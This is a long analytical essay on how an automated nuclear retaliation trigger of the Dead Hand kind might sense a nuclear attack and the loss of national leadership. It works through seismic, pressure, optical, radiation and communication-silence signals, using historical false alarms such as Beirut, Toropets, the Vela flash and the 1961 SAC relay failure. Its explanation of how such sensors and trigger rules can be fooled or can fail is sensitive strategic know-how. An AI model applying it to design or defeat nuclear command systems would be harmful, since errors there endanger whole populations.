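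Another method compares body waves with surface waves. A contained explosion generates weak surface waves for the size of its P wave, while a shallow earthquake generates strong ones. The comparison works best on long-period surface waves at distant stations. At about 3 km per second, these waves take about 11 minutes to travel 2,000 km. At short range, the body and surface waves overlap, and a detection system has little time to separate them.

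This method can fail for an air burst even when there is plenty of time. Berezina and colleagues found that the Semipalatinsk air bursts produced powerful surface waves and an unclear P wave, a combination that suggests an earthquake by the standards of underground testing.

Analysts can also compare P waves with S waves, since an explosion should produce strong P waves relative to its S waves. Records of the 2022 explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed strong P energy and much less S energy, according to *North Stream Underwater Blasts in the Baltic Sea on 26 September 2022* (2023). *Seismoacoustic Summary Analysis of the 2020 Beirut Explosion* also describes the P waves from Beirut as explosion-like.

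The evidence is less encouraging for nuclear air bursts. At a station about 170 km from the Semipalatinsk site, Berezina and colleagues found that S waves were larger than P waves in every explosion record they compared, including those of two underground nuclear tests and a 100-ton chemical charge. A rule that required P to exceed S would have rejected all of these explosions at that range. In records from about 2,000 km away, P was larger than the later Lg wave for an underground test at China's Lop Nor site, and Lg was larger for a nearby earthquake. The two waves were about equal for an atmospheric test.

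The sound wave from an air burst presses on the ground as it passes, and several regional stations recorded this as a separate train of oscillations on their seismograms. This signal can show that the source was in the air. But it would reach a station 328 km away about 18 minutes after the explosion, and a large chemical explosion also produces it.

A classifier tuned on underground tests could therefore misclassify a real attack as an earthquake, causing the retaliation trigger to miss it. Tuning one on air bursts is difficult because the data are old. China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980, and most of the others took place before 1963, when few sensitive stations were operating.

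Perfectly separating explosions from earthquakes would still not establish that an explosion was nuclear. In their 1998 comparison, Khalturin and colleagues saw no systematic difference between chemical and nuclear explosions in how efficiently they could generate seismic waves. A seismic trigger can therefore exclude chemical explosions only by size, which it measures poorly for bursts above ground.

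### Peak pressure, duration and distance

Pressure sensors avoid the problem of coupling to the ground because the blast reaches them through the air. When the shock front arrives, the pressure jumps almost instantly to a maximum, and the height of this jump above normal atmospheric pressure is called the peak overpressure. The pressure then falls back to normal over a period called the positive phase, and dips below normal before recovering.

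Pilger and colleagues matched the lightest class of building damage in Beirut to blast pressures of 1–3.5 kilopascals and the heaviest to 20–60 kilopascals. For comparison, normal atmospheric pressure is about 101 kilopascals.

Peak overpressure depends on both the energy of the explosion and the distance to it. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy can raise 1,000 times the volume of air to the same pressure, but the radius of that volume is only ten times larger. For an explosion of energy $W$ at distance $R$, in similar surroundings, the peak therefore depends only on the scaled distance

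$$Z = \frac{R}{W^{1/3}}$$

and at equal $Z$ the duration grows in proportion to $W^{1/3}$.

Compare a megaton burst 20 km from a sensor with a kiloton of munitions exploding 2 km away:

$$\frac{20}{1000^{1/3}} = \frac{2}{1^{1/3}} = 2 \text{ km per cube root of a kiloton}$$

The two explosions produce the same peak pressure at the sensor, although one has a thousandth of the energy of the other. A simple pressure switch, which closes whenever the pressure exceeds a set value, would respond identically to both. (The match is slightly worse than it looks. A nuclear weapon gives off much of its energy as heat and radiation, so a kiloton of TNT produces a stronger blast than a kiloton of nuclear yield.)

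The megaton burst raises the pressure for ten times as long as the munitions do, for example 4 seconds rather than 0.4. A gauge that records the whole pressure curve can therefore distinguish the two, provided that the pulse comes from a single explosion.

An ammunition depot rarely explodes all at once. If ten stacks exploded over 4 seconds, a fast gauge would record ten short spikes, but a slow one might blur them into a single long pulse. A timer that measured only from the first rise to the last fall would also read 4 seconds. Checking the duration is therefore a reasonable way to rule out a single chemical explosion, but it works poorly for a burning depot unless the gauge is fast and the rule takes the shape of the curve into account.

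A distant station can also record one explosion as several. A monitoring station in Tunisia, 2,455 km from Beirut, recorded the 2020 blast as separate pulses because the sound traveled through the upper atmosphere along several paths. A rule that counted each pulse as a warhead would have registered several warheads. The signal also began nearly two hours after the explosion, so stations this far away are too slow for a trigger that must act within minutes.

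A few stations at medium range cannot cover a whole country either. Pilger and colleagues describe an acoustic shadow zone that regularly extends up to about 200 km from a surface explosion, where the sound bends upward and passes over the instruments. The 1961 bomb broke some windows as far as 900 km away, but designers could not count on ordinary warheads being detectable at such distances. They would need gauges close to each likely target, where an attack would destroy them.

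### Explosions that resemble an attack

The table compares two nuclear air bursts with two wartime or storage accidents. The magnitudes come from different agencies and use different scales, so small differences between them mean little.

| Event | Energy released | Reported magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet air burst, Novaya Zemlya, 1961 | 50–58 megatons | 5.0–5.25 |
| Soviet air burst, Semipalatinsk, 1962 | 12 kilotons | 2.8 |
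| Beirut port, 2020 | About 1 kiloton | 3.2 |
| Toropets ammunition depot, main blast, 2024 | About 0.2 kilotons | 2.5 or 3.2 |

The 2020 Beirut port explosion registered a higher seismic magnitude than a nuclear bomb detonated in 1962 that released about twelve times as much energy. Any magnitude threshold low enough to detect that bomb would therefore also have been triggered by the Beirut explosion.

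On August 4, 2020, about 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate detonated in a warehouse at the port of Beirut. The yield is still uncertain, despite plentiful video, satellite images and instrument records. Pilger and colleagues estimated 0.13 to 2 kilotons, with the lowest values coming from the seismic magnitude. *Seismoacoustic Summary Analysis of the 2020 Beirut Explosion* gives about 1.0 to 2.75 kilotons, and Chemistry World's *New analysis puts more accurate figure on size* (2021) reports about 1 kiloton. Researchers had months to work and still disagreed this much, so an automatic estimate made in the first few minutes will probably be worse.

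The Toropets explosion is closer to what an armed trigger would face, because it happened in a war, inside a nuclear-armed state. On September 18, 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a depot in Russia's Tver region that held about 30,000 tons of munitions, according to NIEP (2024), the Romanian institute whose stations also detected the blast. A mushroom cloud rose over the site. Euromaidan Press' *17 “earthquakes” shake Russian Tver Oblast* reports that the Norwegian seismic array NORSAR detected 17 events there in five and a half hours, the strongest of magnitude 2.5. GZERO Media's *Ukraine’s drones trigger a major blast inside Russia* (2024) gives a magnitude of 3.2.

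An analyst quoted by Reuters, in a report reposted by the disaster-alert service RSOE EDIS, estimated from video that the main blast was equivalent to 200 to 240 tons of high explosive. This fits the seismic data reasonably well. Given the magnitude deficits that Khalturin and colleagues found for surface charges, a blast of that size should have a magnitude of about 2.5 to 3.1. If all 30,000 tons had exploded together, the magnitude would have been above 4, so most of the munitions must have burned or exploded separately.

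By cube-root scaling, a pressure gauge 1 km from the main blast would have recorded roughly the same peak as one 16 or 17 km from a megaton burst. Official announcements might not have cleared up the confusion. Russia reported shooting down 54 drones over five regions that night but did not mention Tver (Business Day, *Drone attack triggers earthquake sized blast in Russia*, 2024).

Smaller strikes are far more common. Goertz-Allmann, Dando and colleagues (2024), in *Near-real time detection of conflict-related explosions or suspicious events using seismological data*, counted more than 1,200 explosions in three Ukrainian provinces between February and November 2022, or at least four a day. Most would probably be too weak to reach a sensible threshold. But they show that conventional war can quickly fill a seismic network with real explosions, so the peacetime rate of look-alike events is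 a poor guide to the rate in a crisis.

An asteroid can release as much energy as a nuclear weapon. In February 2013, one about 20 meters across broke up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, releasing energy that most estimates put at 400 to 500 kilotons. The blast wave broke windows across the city and injured more than a thousand people. Measuring the duration of the blast wave would help less here than with munitions, because the asteroid released as much energy as a large warhead. The event differed from a nuclear strike mainly in its great height and long path through the air, which a single gauge on the ground cannot measure.

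A smaller asteroid caused more concern about nuclear war. On June 6, 2002, American satellites detected its explosion over the Mediterranean, which SpaceNews put at 12 kilotons. India and Pakistan were then in a military standoff over Kashmir. Worden (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told a congressional subcommittee that if the object had arrived at the same latitude a few hours earlier, it could have exploded over one of the two countries. As far as he knew, neither had sensors that could distinguish such an impact from a nuclear detonation, and he feared that the resulting panic could start a nuclear war.

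Worden, a general at US Strategic Command, had a reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a center that would warn of asteroid impacts. Both governments would also have had people who could wait for reports from the ground. The risk is greater with an armed trigger set to treat a flash and a pressure pulse as proof of attack. Worden said that American satellites detected about 30 bursts a year, though few were as large as this one. He also said that the data took several weeks to reach scientists, which would be too late to prevent a launch by an automated system.

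### What a network of stations can resolve

Defenders of such a trigger can reply that it would rely on a network of sensors rather than a single switch. A network can locate the source of a shock and estimate its energy, which removes much of the ambiguity about its cause.

In the munitions example, the first gauge cannot distinguish a kiloton at 2 km from a megaton at 20 km. A second gauge, 10 km farther away along the same line, can help distinguish them because the pressure of a weak blast wave falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance. If the source is the depot, the second gauge is 12 km from it, six times as far as the first, and the pressure there will be about a sixth as high. If the source is the megaton burst, the second gauge is 30 km away, one and a half times as far as the first, and the pressure will be about a third lower. The wave takes about half a minute to travel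 between the gauges, a small delay for a system that must already wait to see whether communications return.

Seismic networks can similarly locate an explosion. Three stations can in principle determine its time and map position, a fourth adds the depth, and extra stations reveal errors. Goertz-Allmann and colleagues detected explosions in a war zone in near-real time, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

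Location accuracy is harder to judge. Pilger and colleagues report that regional seismic stations located the Beirut explosion to within 1 km, but they had limited the search to about 1 km around the known site. Their other methods give better evidence of accuracy. Sound waves recorded by seismometers on Cyprus gave a position 4.8 km off, and the distant infrasound stations were off by 44 to 56 km. A 5 km error could be enough to confuse an explosion at a depot with one at a nearby command post.

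Enough of the network also has to survive the attack to measure it. Suppose each station has a 50% chance of surviving and staying connected, and the system needs at least four. The chance that enough stations remain is about 19% with five stations in the area and about 93% with twelve. These figures assume that stations fail independently. The 93% would be far too high if all twelve stations depended on one relay that the attack could destroy.

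Designers must decide what the trigger does when too few stations report. If it stays inactive, an attacker can disable it by cutting the network. If it relies on the remaining sensors, it can no longer rule out a depot explosion, at a time when a conventional war has made one likely. A proposal that cites the accuracy of the full network should also state what the trigger does when the network is damaged.

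With enough stations, a designer could require an estimated yield of at least, say, 20 kilotons. This would exclude the Beirut and Toropets explosions but not the Chelyabinsk meteor, and it would also exclude an attack on the leadership with a single small warhead. The estimate would have to be based on air pressure at known distances, because the standard seismic formula would put the largest bomb ever exploded at 12 kilotons at most, below the threshold.

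## Detecting a nuclear strike by light and radiation

Shock and pressure sensors can detect a large explosion but can't show that it was nuclear. Light and radiation are better evidence of that, and three of the Soviet witnesses who described the Dead Hand said it had sensors for both. However, other events can produce similar light or radiation.

### The double flash

A nuclear explosion in the lower atmosphere brightens, dims and brightens again, as Wright and De Geer (2017) explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. Within a microsecond, the bomb's energy turns its materials into a plasma at about 10 million degrees. X-rays from the plasma heat the nearby air to about a million degrees, and the hot air and debris form a fireball.

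The fireball's brightness depends on its surface area and temperature. At first the area grows fast enough to outweigh the cooling, and the light peaks in a fraction of a millisecond. Then the cooling outweighs the growth, and the light fades. An opaque shock front now blocks light from the hotter gas inside. As the front expands and cools further, it becomes transparent and lets that light escape, producing a second peak at about 6,000 degrees, close to the temperature of the sun's surface. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries about 99% of the energy in the two pulses.

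A bhangmeter, an optical detector that dates back to 1948, records brightness over time and can therefore separate the two peaks. It works equally well for fission and fusion weapons, because the timing of the peaks and the dip depends on the total energy, not on how the bomb produced it.

A larger fireball takes longer to expand and cool, so the second peak comes later. *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*, a chapter in Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan's 1977 handbook on nuclear weapons, covers this part of the explosion. Their relation for bursts in the lower atmosphere, with the yield $W$ in kilotons, is

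$$t_{\max} \approx 0.0417\,W^{0.44} \text{ seconds}$$

The second peak of light comes about 0.04 seconds after a 1-kiloton explosion. The delay is proportional to the yield raised to the power 0.44, so for 1 megaton it is about 21 times longer ($1000^{0.44}$), or about 0.87 seconds.

A detector has to infer the yield from the time of the peak, which magnifies errors because the yield varies as the time to the power $1/0.44$, or about 2.3. Fits to test data have an uncertainty of about 20% in the time. A peak that comes 20% late makes the yield look about 50% too high, and one 20% early makes it look about 40% too low. These errors are still far smaller than those of a seismic estimate of an air burst, which can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

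The double flash is also hard to imitate. Even a chemical explosion as large as the one in Beirut is not hot enough to produce it. Lightning can trigger a bhangmeter but lasts only about a millisecond, while a meteor brightens much more slowly. Wright and De Geer note that other natural processes might reproduce either the brightness or the timing, but not both.

However, some real nuclear explosions also lack a normal double flash. According to Glasstone and Dolan, an explosion above about 100,000 feet (30 km) produces only one pulse, which lasts a second or less even for a megaton weapon. An attacker might well begin with such an explosion to damage electronics on the ground, and a rule that required two pulses would miss it.

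In a heavy attack, a second warhead might explode before the light from the first had faded, because the effective pulse from a 10-megaton air burst lasts more than 20 seconds. The detector would then record extra peaks, and a strict rule could reject the whole curve.

### The Bomb Alarm System

In the 1960s the United States built the Bomb Alarm System, a national network that detected nuclear explosions by their flash. Western Union, then the country's largest digital communications operator according to computer.rip's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022), began designing it in 1959. The network became operational on September 1, 1962, according to a NORAD historical summary. It had sensors at 98 locations in the continental United States and at two early-warning radar sites, Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. It reported the time and place of nuclear detonations to military and civilian headquarters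 but could not launch weapons.

Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes the sensors as white canisters topped with a lens like a lighthouse's. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm*, Western Union mounted them on poles and buildings, several miles apart, around cities and bases. Photocells behind the lens reacted to the flash, and before the blast destroyed the sensor, it signaled a control center.

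The second peak of light from a megaton explosion comes within a second, while the blast wave takes roughly 20 to 30 seconds to travel 10 km. A sensor at that distance would therefore have plenty of time to report, but one directly under the explosion might have none. Spacing the sensors apart made it likely that at least one would survive long enough to report.

The signals traveled over commercial telephone or telegraph lines. By the start of 1966, the network had 99 instrumented areas, six master control centers and 12 display facilities, according to NORAD (1966). It monitored its sensors continuously, so operators could tell a broken sensor from one that had detected an explosion. According to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a list of incidents compiled by a physician, the display showed green for a working sensor, yellow for one that had failed or lost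 contact, and red for a detonation.

According to the museum page, lightning, sunlight and electrical surges did not affect the alarm, because its photocells reacted only to a nuclear flash. The circuits between the sensor and the display could still fail, and in Phillips's account they did so during the blackout of November 9, 1965, which cut power to much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. Every alarm in the affected area should have turned yellow, but circuit errors turned two alarms in different cities red, and the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian federal agency, went on full alert.

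The official investigation supports only part of this story. The Federal Power Commission (1965) found that the blackout began when a protective relay disconnected a power line at a hydroelectric plant in Ontario. The failure spread over 80,000 square miles and affected about 30 million people. The commission confirms that the Office of Emergency Planning assumed "a preliminary war stance", but attributes this to the size of the outage, which suggested that it might not be an accident. Its section on national defense does not mention bomb alarms, and it found that communications between major military installations were intact. The red signals are therefore plausible, but no primary source supports them.

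If Phillips is right, the incident is a serious warning for trigger designers, because two red signals from different cities would satisfy a rule that required two nuclear explosions. The blackout would also have silenced other lines at the same time. The commission reported that telegraph companies' commercial private-wire services nearly stopped in the affected area, although most vital government services continued or returned quickly.

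### The Vela flash of 1979

Satellites can watch far more territory than sensors on poles. At 00:53 UTC on September 22, 1979, both bhangmeters on Vela 6911, an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The light dipped to its minimum after 5 milliseconds and reached its second peak after 53. By Glasstone and Dolan's relation, the time of the second peak corresponds to a yield of about 1.7 kilotons, in line with computer models that gave 1 to 2 kilotons.

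Most government scientists and analysts initially thought the signal came from a nuclear test, according to the National Security Archive (2016). The White House then appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, at first also thought it was a test but changed his mind while serving on the panel. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion.

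The panel's main objection was a mismatch between the two detectors' readings. One detector was more sensitive than the other, so their readings normally differed, but for a distant source, a given reading on one should always correspond to a particular reading on the other. The panel compared the signal with those from 12 earlier nuclear explosions that Vela 6911 had recorded, and found that the first pulse fitted the usual pattern but the second did not.

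A source close to the satellite could explain this, because its light would reach the two detectors from different angles. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and that sunlight had reflected off the debris. It thought the event probably belonged to the Vela "zoo", the hundred or so signals that remained unexplained after analysts had traced hundreds of thousands of other non-nuclear triggers to causes such as lightning and cosmic rays.

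Wright and De Geer consider a satellite fault more likely. Once triggered, the detectors stopped correcting for background light, which gradually distorted the rest of the recording. In earlier explosions the distortion typically began after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel excluded the distorted part of each recording. Tests after September 1979 showed that the distortion could now begin within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and in one case it began after 2. The Vela recording could therefore have been distorted from the start of the second pulse.

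The panel also had no recent explosion to compare fairly with the flash. A memory fault had erased the later part of the recordings the satellite made from July 1972 to March 1978. Between then and the flash, the satellite recorded only one confirmed nuclear explosion, which was too weak to trigger the less sensitive of its two detectors. Laser tests showed that both detectors were working normally, but a laser pulse does not have the shape of a nuclear flash.

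Wright and De Geer also object to the meteoroid theory on physical grounds. Solar panels covered most of the satellite, and an impact on one would throw most of the debris away from the detectors' view. The remaining debris seems unlikely to produce two separate pulses with the right timing.

One of their statistical arguments is weaker than it looks. They estimate a 1.7% chance that a zoo event would roughly match the Vela flash in brightness and last more than 100 milliseconds. From this they infer one such event in 5,000, or one in almost 1,400 years of observation by a single sensor. But 1.7% is one in 59, which at the recorded rate of 83 zoo events in 22.8 sensor-years means about one every 16 sensor-years. Their better argument is that, as far as the published reports show, no zoo event produced the full double flash on both detectors with consistent yields.

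A companion paper by De Geer and Wright (2018) argues that underwater sound signals and radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep are also consistent with a low-yield explosion. A nuclear test now seems the most likely explanation. However, Cohen and Burr note in their report on a 2019 conference of former officials that American agencies never reached a consensus.

Specialists could not settle the question quickly because the usual checks failed. The other satellites recorded nothing, perhaps because cloud blocked the flash or it was outside their view. Searches at the time found no fallout that would confirm a test. Much of the technical analysis was classified, and some of the main reports became available only around 2006.

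A retaliation trigger would have had to classify the same signal within minutes. It would have accepted the signal if it required only a double flash on both detectors. If it also required the detectors to agree throughout both pulses, it would have rejected the signal and would probably have missed a real nuclear explosion. The choice between these rules depended on whether an aging satellite was distorting its own readings, which engineers investigated only after the event.

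Vela 6911 also could not locate the flash precisely. Its field of view for the event stretched from southern Africa to about the South Pole, so a single satellite of this type could not have established that an explosion was on home territory. A modern network should do much better, because several satellites that detect the same flash can locate it by comparing arrival times.

### Prompt radiation, fallout and the electromagnetic pulse

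A nuclear explosion produces radiation in two forms that a trigger would have to treat differently. Prompt radiation, mainly gamma rays and neutrons, comes from the explosion itself and lasts about a minute at most. Fallout is radioactive material that the wind carries away before it settles.

Prompt radiation arrives almost immediately, but air absorbs it. For gamma rays, the dose $D$ at distance $R$ falls roughly as

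$$D \propto \frac{e^{-R/\lambda}}{R^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the distance over which air reduces the radiation by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 350 meters. A sensor 3 km from the explosion would then receive about 2,700 times less than one at 1 km. Like pressure gauges, radiation sensors would therefore have to stand close to every likely target.

Few other events in the open air produce a similar brief burst of radiation. A reactor accident or an uncontrolled chain reaction in a nuclear plant could produce one near a sensor, and a faulty sensor could register one anywhere. Combining a radiation sensor with a bhangmeter would help rule out these false alarms, since neither a nuclear accident nor a faulty radiation sensor would produce a double flash of light.

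Fallout can reach sensors much farther away, but it arrives late. In a 40 km/h wind, it takes two and a half hours to travel 100 km, and a station upwind may never detect it. An air burst whose fireball does not touch the ground leaves little fallout nearby, so a trigger that required fallout could miss an attack that used only air bursts.

The Chernobyl accident shows how widely fallout can spread without a nuclear explosion. On the morning of April 28, 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation monitor with contamination on his shoes. Managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent most of the staff away. Measurements elsewhere in Sweden soon showed that the material had come from outside the plant. Its source was a reactor about 1,100 km away in Soviet Ukraine that had exploded more than two days earlier. The cloud had moved at an average of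 about 20 km/h.

Laboratory analysis can distinguish material released by a reactor from bomb fallout. A reactor gradually builds up cesium-134, for example, while a bomb produces very little. A simple radiation meter measures only total intensity, so it cannot tell them apart. Adding more meters would not help, because a single radioactive cloud can set off all of them over several days. A trigger would need instruments that identify individual isotopes, and enough time to use them.

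The accident at Nyonoksa more closely matches a retaliation trigger because it produced several indicators inside a nuclear-armed state. On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed at least five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. American officials later attributed it to the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile. Russia's weather service reported radiation of up to 16 times the normal level in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Seismic and infrasound stations run for the nuclear test-ban treaty also detected the explosion.

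Within days, two Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity for the treaty organization, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data, and two more soon followed. The organization said the operators had reported communication and network problems. Outside experts suspected that Russia was trying to hide details of the weapon.

A well-designed trigger could have ruled out a nuclear attack at Nyonoksa. The radiation was far too weak, and the silent stations were hundreds or thousands of kilometers away, too far for such a small explosion to damage them. But a crude rule that counted ground shock, raised radiation and missing stations would have found all three. Designers therefore need to make the trigger check whether an explosion of the measured size could have silenced a station, and whether the station went silent at the right time.

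Nuclear explosions also produce an electromagnetic pulse, a sudden burst of radio energy created when gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The US Air Force planned to use this signal in a detection system called 477L. Its prototype was to have seismic, optical and electromagnetic sensors at four sites around Washington. NORAD's summary for late 1962 records that the second phase, which would have covered target areas across the United States and Canada, had been sent back for further study.

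Lightning is the most obvious thing to mistake for the pulse. A solar storm disturbs radio equipment for much longer, but it can also be mistaken for an attack. In May 1967 a solar flare jammed American missile-warning radars. According to Astronomy's *May 23, 1967*, the military interpreted the interference as an incoming Soviet attack and told nuclear-armed aircraft to be "ready to launch". Solar forecasters then persuaded commanders that the sun was responsible. An automatic trigger would have needed the forecasters' solar data as an input and a rule for using it.

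### Nuclear explosions that are not attacks

Even if its sensors counted nuclear explosions without error, an automated system could still retaliate for the wrong reason, because an explosion may come from an accident, a terrorist device or a missile launched by mistake.

A weapon accident is the least likely of these to fool a good light sensor, because designers try to ensure that a warhead produces almost no nuclear yield if its conventional explosives go off by accident. Such an accident may scatter plutonium, as happened when an American bomber crashed near Thule in 1968, but it should not produce a double flash. The risk is small but hard to dismiss. Besides the 1977 fire in Kamchatka, Podvig reports that two Soviet missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, and that the submarine *Ekaterinburg*, possibly carrying 64 warheads, caught fire in dry dock in 2011.

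A terrorist nuclear bomb in the capital would be much harder for a trigger to handle, because a real nuclear explosion could kill the leaders and cut their communications. A launch in response would not strictly be a false activation, since a nuclear attack and decapitation would both have occurred, but the missiles would fly at the preset targets regardless of who had planted the bomb.

A single missile launched by mistake may cause several explosions. If *Ekaterinburg* did carry 64 warheads on its 16 missiles, each missile had four. One mistaken launch could therefore activate a trigger designed to ignore small accidents by requiring four nuclear explosions.

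| Event | Nuclear explosions | Could it cut off the leadership? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident with one warhead | Usually none, at most one | Only if near the command posts |
| Terrorist bomb in the capital | One | Yes |
| Mistaken launch of one four-warhead missile | Up to four | Yes, if its targets include command posts |
| Deliberate small strike on the leadership | One to several | Yes |
| Deliberate large attack | Dozens or more | Yes |

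Human leaders might show restraint in the first three cases. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single detonation, but this relies on a 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of Soviet strategic forces, so it is only suggestive evidence of policy. The idea is still reasonable, because leaders could ask whether a crisis had preceded the explosion, wait for further explosions, or take a call from a foreign government that admitted a mistake.

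Designers could copy some of this restraint. Soviet early warning already distinguished "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". A trigger could require explosions in several widely separated regions, since the warheads of one missile can reach only a limited area. It could also ignore a lone explosion at one of the country's own weapon bases unless others followed within an hour.

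Like requiring more explosions, this condition would make the system miss a small strike on the leadership. The sensors cannot distinguish that strike from a terrorist bomb of the same size in the same place. Missile tracks could help, but a bomb hidden in a truck leaves none, whether a terrorist group or an enemy state planted it.

Unlike human restraint, a fixed rule for restraint also requires the government to decide in advance how many nuclear explosions it will leave unanswered if its leaders are dead. An enemy who learned that number could plan an attack just below it.

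## Deciding from lost communications that the leadership is dead

A trigger has to infer from its communication lines whether the country's leaders can still give orders, because even a perfect count of nuclear explosions would not establish this. Perimeter's reserve post did so by checking for contact with the leadership and the General Staff. The equipment can record only that expected messages have stopped arriving.

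### How a machine detects silence

A receiver cannot distinguish a dead line from an idle one, so engineers usually have the sender transmit a heartbeat. This is a short message sent at regular intervals, such as every ten seconds. Each valid message restarts a timer at the receiver. If the timer reaches a preset limit, the receiver treats contact as lost.

A command post can send its heartbeat over several routes, such as buried cable, satellite and long-wave radio. The trigger should then treat contact as lost only when every route has been silent for the full time limit. If $t_i$ is the time of the last valid message on route $i$, and $T$ is the limit, the silence condition holds at time $t$ when

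$$t - \max_i t_i > T$$

One valid message on any route resets the timer. A valid message must carry a code that keeps changing, so that an enemy cannot record a heartbeat and replay it after killing the leaders. But if the clocks or keys at the two ends fall out of sync, the receiver will reject genuine messages and treat a working line as silent.

A heartbeat signal shows only that a transmitter is working. In a bunker with its own generator, an automatic transmitter might run for days after everyone inside had died, and the trigger would not respond to the attack. Designers could instead require a person to enter a code every hour, but then the timer would run out if the officer fell asleep, just as it would if the officer had died.

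### What silence can mean

Decapitation is only one of several situations in which the messages stop.

| Situation | Can a lawful leader still command? | Would waiting clear it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone entitled to command is dead | No | No, the silence continues |
| Leaders are alive behind broken lines | Yes, if they find another route | Usually, once repairs finish |
| The trigger's own receiver has failed | Yes | Only if someone notices and repairs it |
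| Leaders or bases keep radio silence on purpose | Yes | Perhaps not while the danger lasts |
| Leaders are moving between command posts | Yes, perhaps after a delay | Usually, once they arrive |
| Command has passed to a successor on an unmonitored line | Yes | No, unless someone updates the trigger |

A failed receiver is the easiest of these to guard against, because designers can install several receivers and have them test one another. Deliberate silence is harder to guard against. Radio transmissions can reveal a leader's position, so leaders have the most reason to stop transmitting when they expect an attack, which is also when the trigger is most likely to be armed.

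Bases may also close their lines for secrecy. Wentworth sent a website about Cold War communications a secondhand account of the 1968 B-52 crash near Thule, Greenland. In it, a man at the base was on the telephone with his parents when an order came to shut down all outgoing communications. The crash had damaged a Bomb Alarm cable and set off a false report of a nuclear detonation, so Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber force, thought for some time that a nuclear bomb had hit the base. Nothing corroborates the story, but such an order is plausible after an accident with nuclear weapons.

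### Choosing the time limit

The time limit $T$ is the main protection against ordinary outages. Suppose, for illustration, that a trigger loses all its links to the leadership ten times a year, and that the lengths of these losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. The expected number per year that last longer than $T$ minutes is then

$$N(T) = 10\,e^{-T/20}$$

This gives about 4.7 outages a year that last longer than 15 minutes and about 0.5 that last longer than an hour. If the silence had to last four hours, an outage not caused by an attack would meet the condition about once in 16,000 years.

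That last figure is far too optimistic. Under the exponential distribution, an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute no matter how long it has lasted. The length of a real outage depends on its cause. Switching to a spare circuit takes minutes, but replacing a burned-out relay station can take a day, so very long outages are more common than the formula predicts.

A second illustrative model has the same number of outages and the same mean length, but 95% of the outages come from minor faults and last 10 minutes on average, and 5% come from serious damage and last 210 minutes on average.

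| Time limit | Outages a year beyond the limit, exponential model | Outages a year beyond the limit, model with serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 hours | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| 4 hours | 0.00006 | 0.16 |

At short limits, the model with serious damage gives slightly fewer false silences than the exponential model. But raising the limit from one hour to four reduces false silences about 8,000-fold in the exponential model and only 2.5-fold in the model with serious damage. Silences that pass the one-hour limit also last longer in the model with serious damage, so the silence condition holds for about 79 minutes a year, compared with 10 in the exponential model. At any point in that time, a false reading from the explosion sensors could complete the trigger condition.

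In the second model, about 94% of outages that have already lasted an hour come from serious damage, and on average they last more than three hours longer. An hour of silence would therefore not be strong evidence that the leaders were dead.

The evidence is weaker still because decapitation is rare. Suppose a system would face a real decapitation once in 200 years of armed operation (nobody knows the true rate). In the exponential model, those 200 years would also contain about 100 outages of more than an hour from other causes. A trigger that relied on silence alone would be right about one time in 101.

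A longer time limit reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that the leadership is dead, but it also delays retaliation, and the country may lose some of its surviving weapons during the delay. If follow-up strikes destroyed half of the remaining missiles every hour, 84% would be left after a 15-minute wait, 50% after an hour and 6% after four hours. The command rockets and the trigger's own receivers would be at risk too. Missiles on submarines would be lost much more slowly, so a country with such a force could set a limit of many hours or even days. It would also need an automated trigger less, because people would have that time to find a surviving leader.

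### Separate lines through one relay station

The number of routes matters less if they share equipment, as an American failure in 1961 showed. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) described it in the *Washington Star* a few months later. At about 5 a.m., during the Berlin crisis, a signal board at SAC headquarters in Omaha indicated a problem with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radars that watched for missiles coming over the Arctic. The officers knew that an attacker might well destroy these radars first. They tried to check with air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

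Either an attack had begun or the equipment had failed, and both seemed unlikely. Intelligence agencies had no reports of Soviet preparations, and duplicate circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same time. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered the bombers on alert to the runways. Contact returned after just over four minutes. SAC let the bombers keep moving as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after Power's order, half of its bomber force was waiting to take off.

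Fryklund reported that the duplicate lines had all run together at one point, where the trouble occurred. The Pentagon refused to release the exact cause or to say whether a person was responsible. Phillips, who follows a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan where sources disagree, dates the failure to November 24 and blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. He adds that a B-52 flying near Thule radioed the radar stations and reported that there had been no attack, a flight Fryklund does not mention. Phillips makes at least one error, including a radar station in England that did not open until 1963, but the two accounts agree that the lines all ran through one point.

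Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much a shared point matters. If each of three independent routes is down 1% of the time, all three are down together for

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001$$

of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose all three pass through one relay station that is down only 0.01% of the time. That station alone silences them for about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long. Adding a fourth or fifth route through the same station would change almost nothing.

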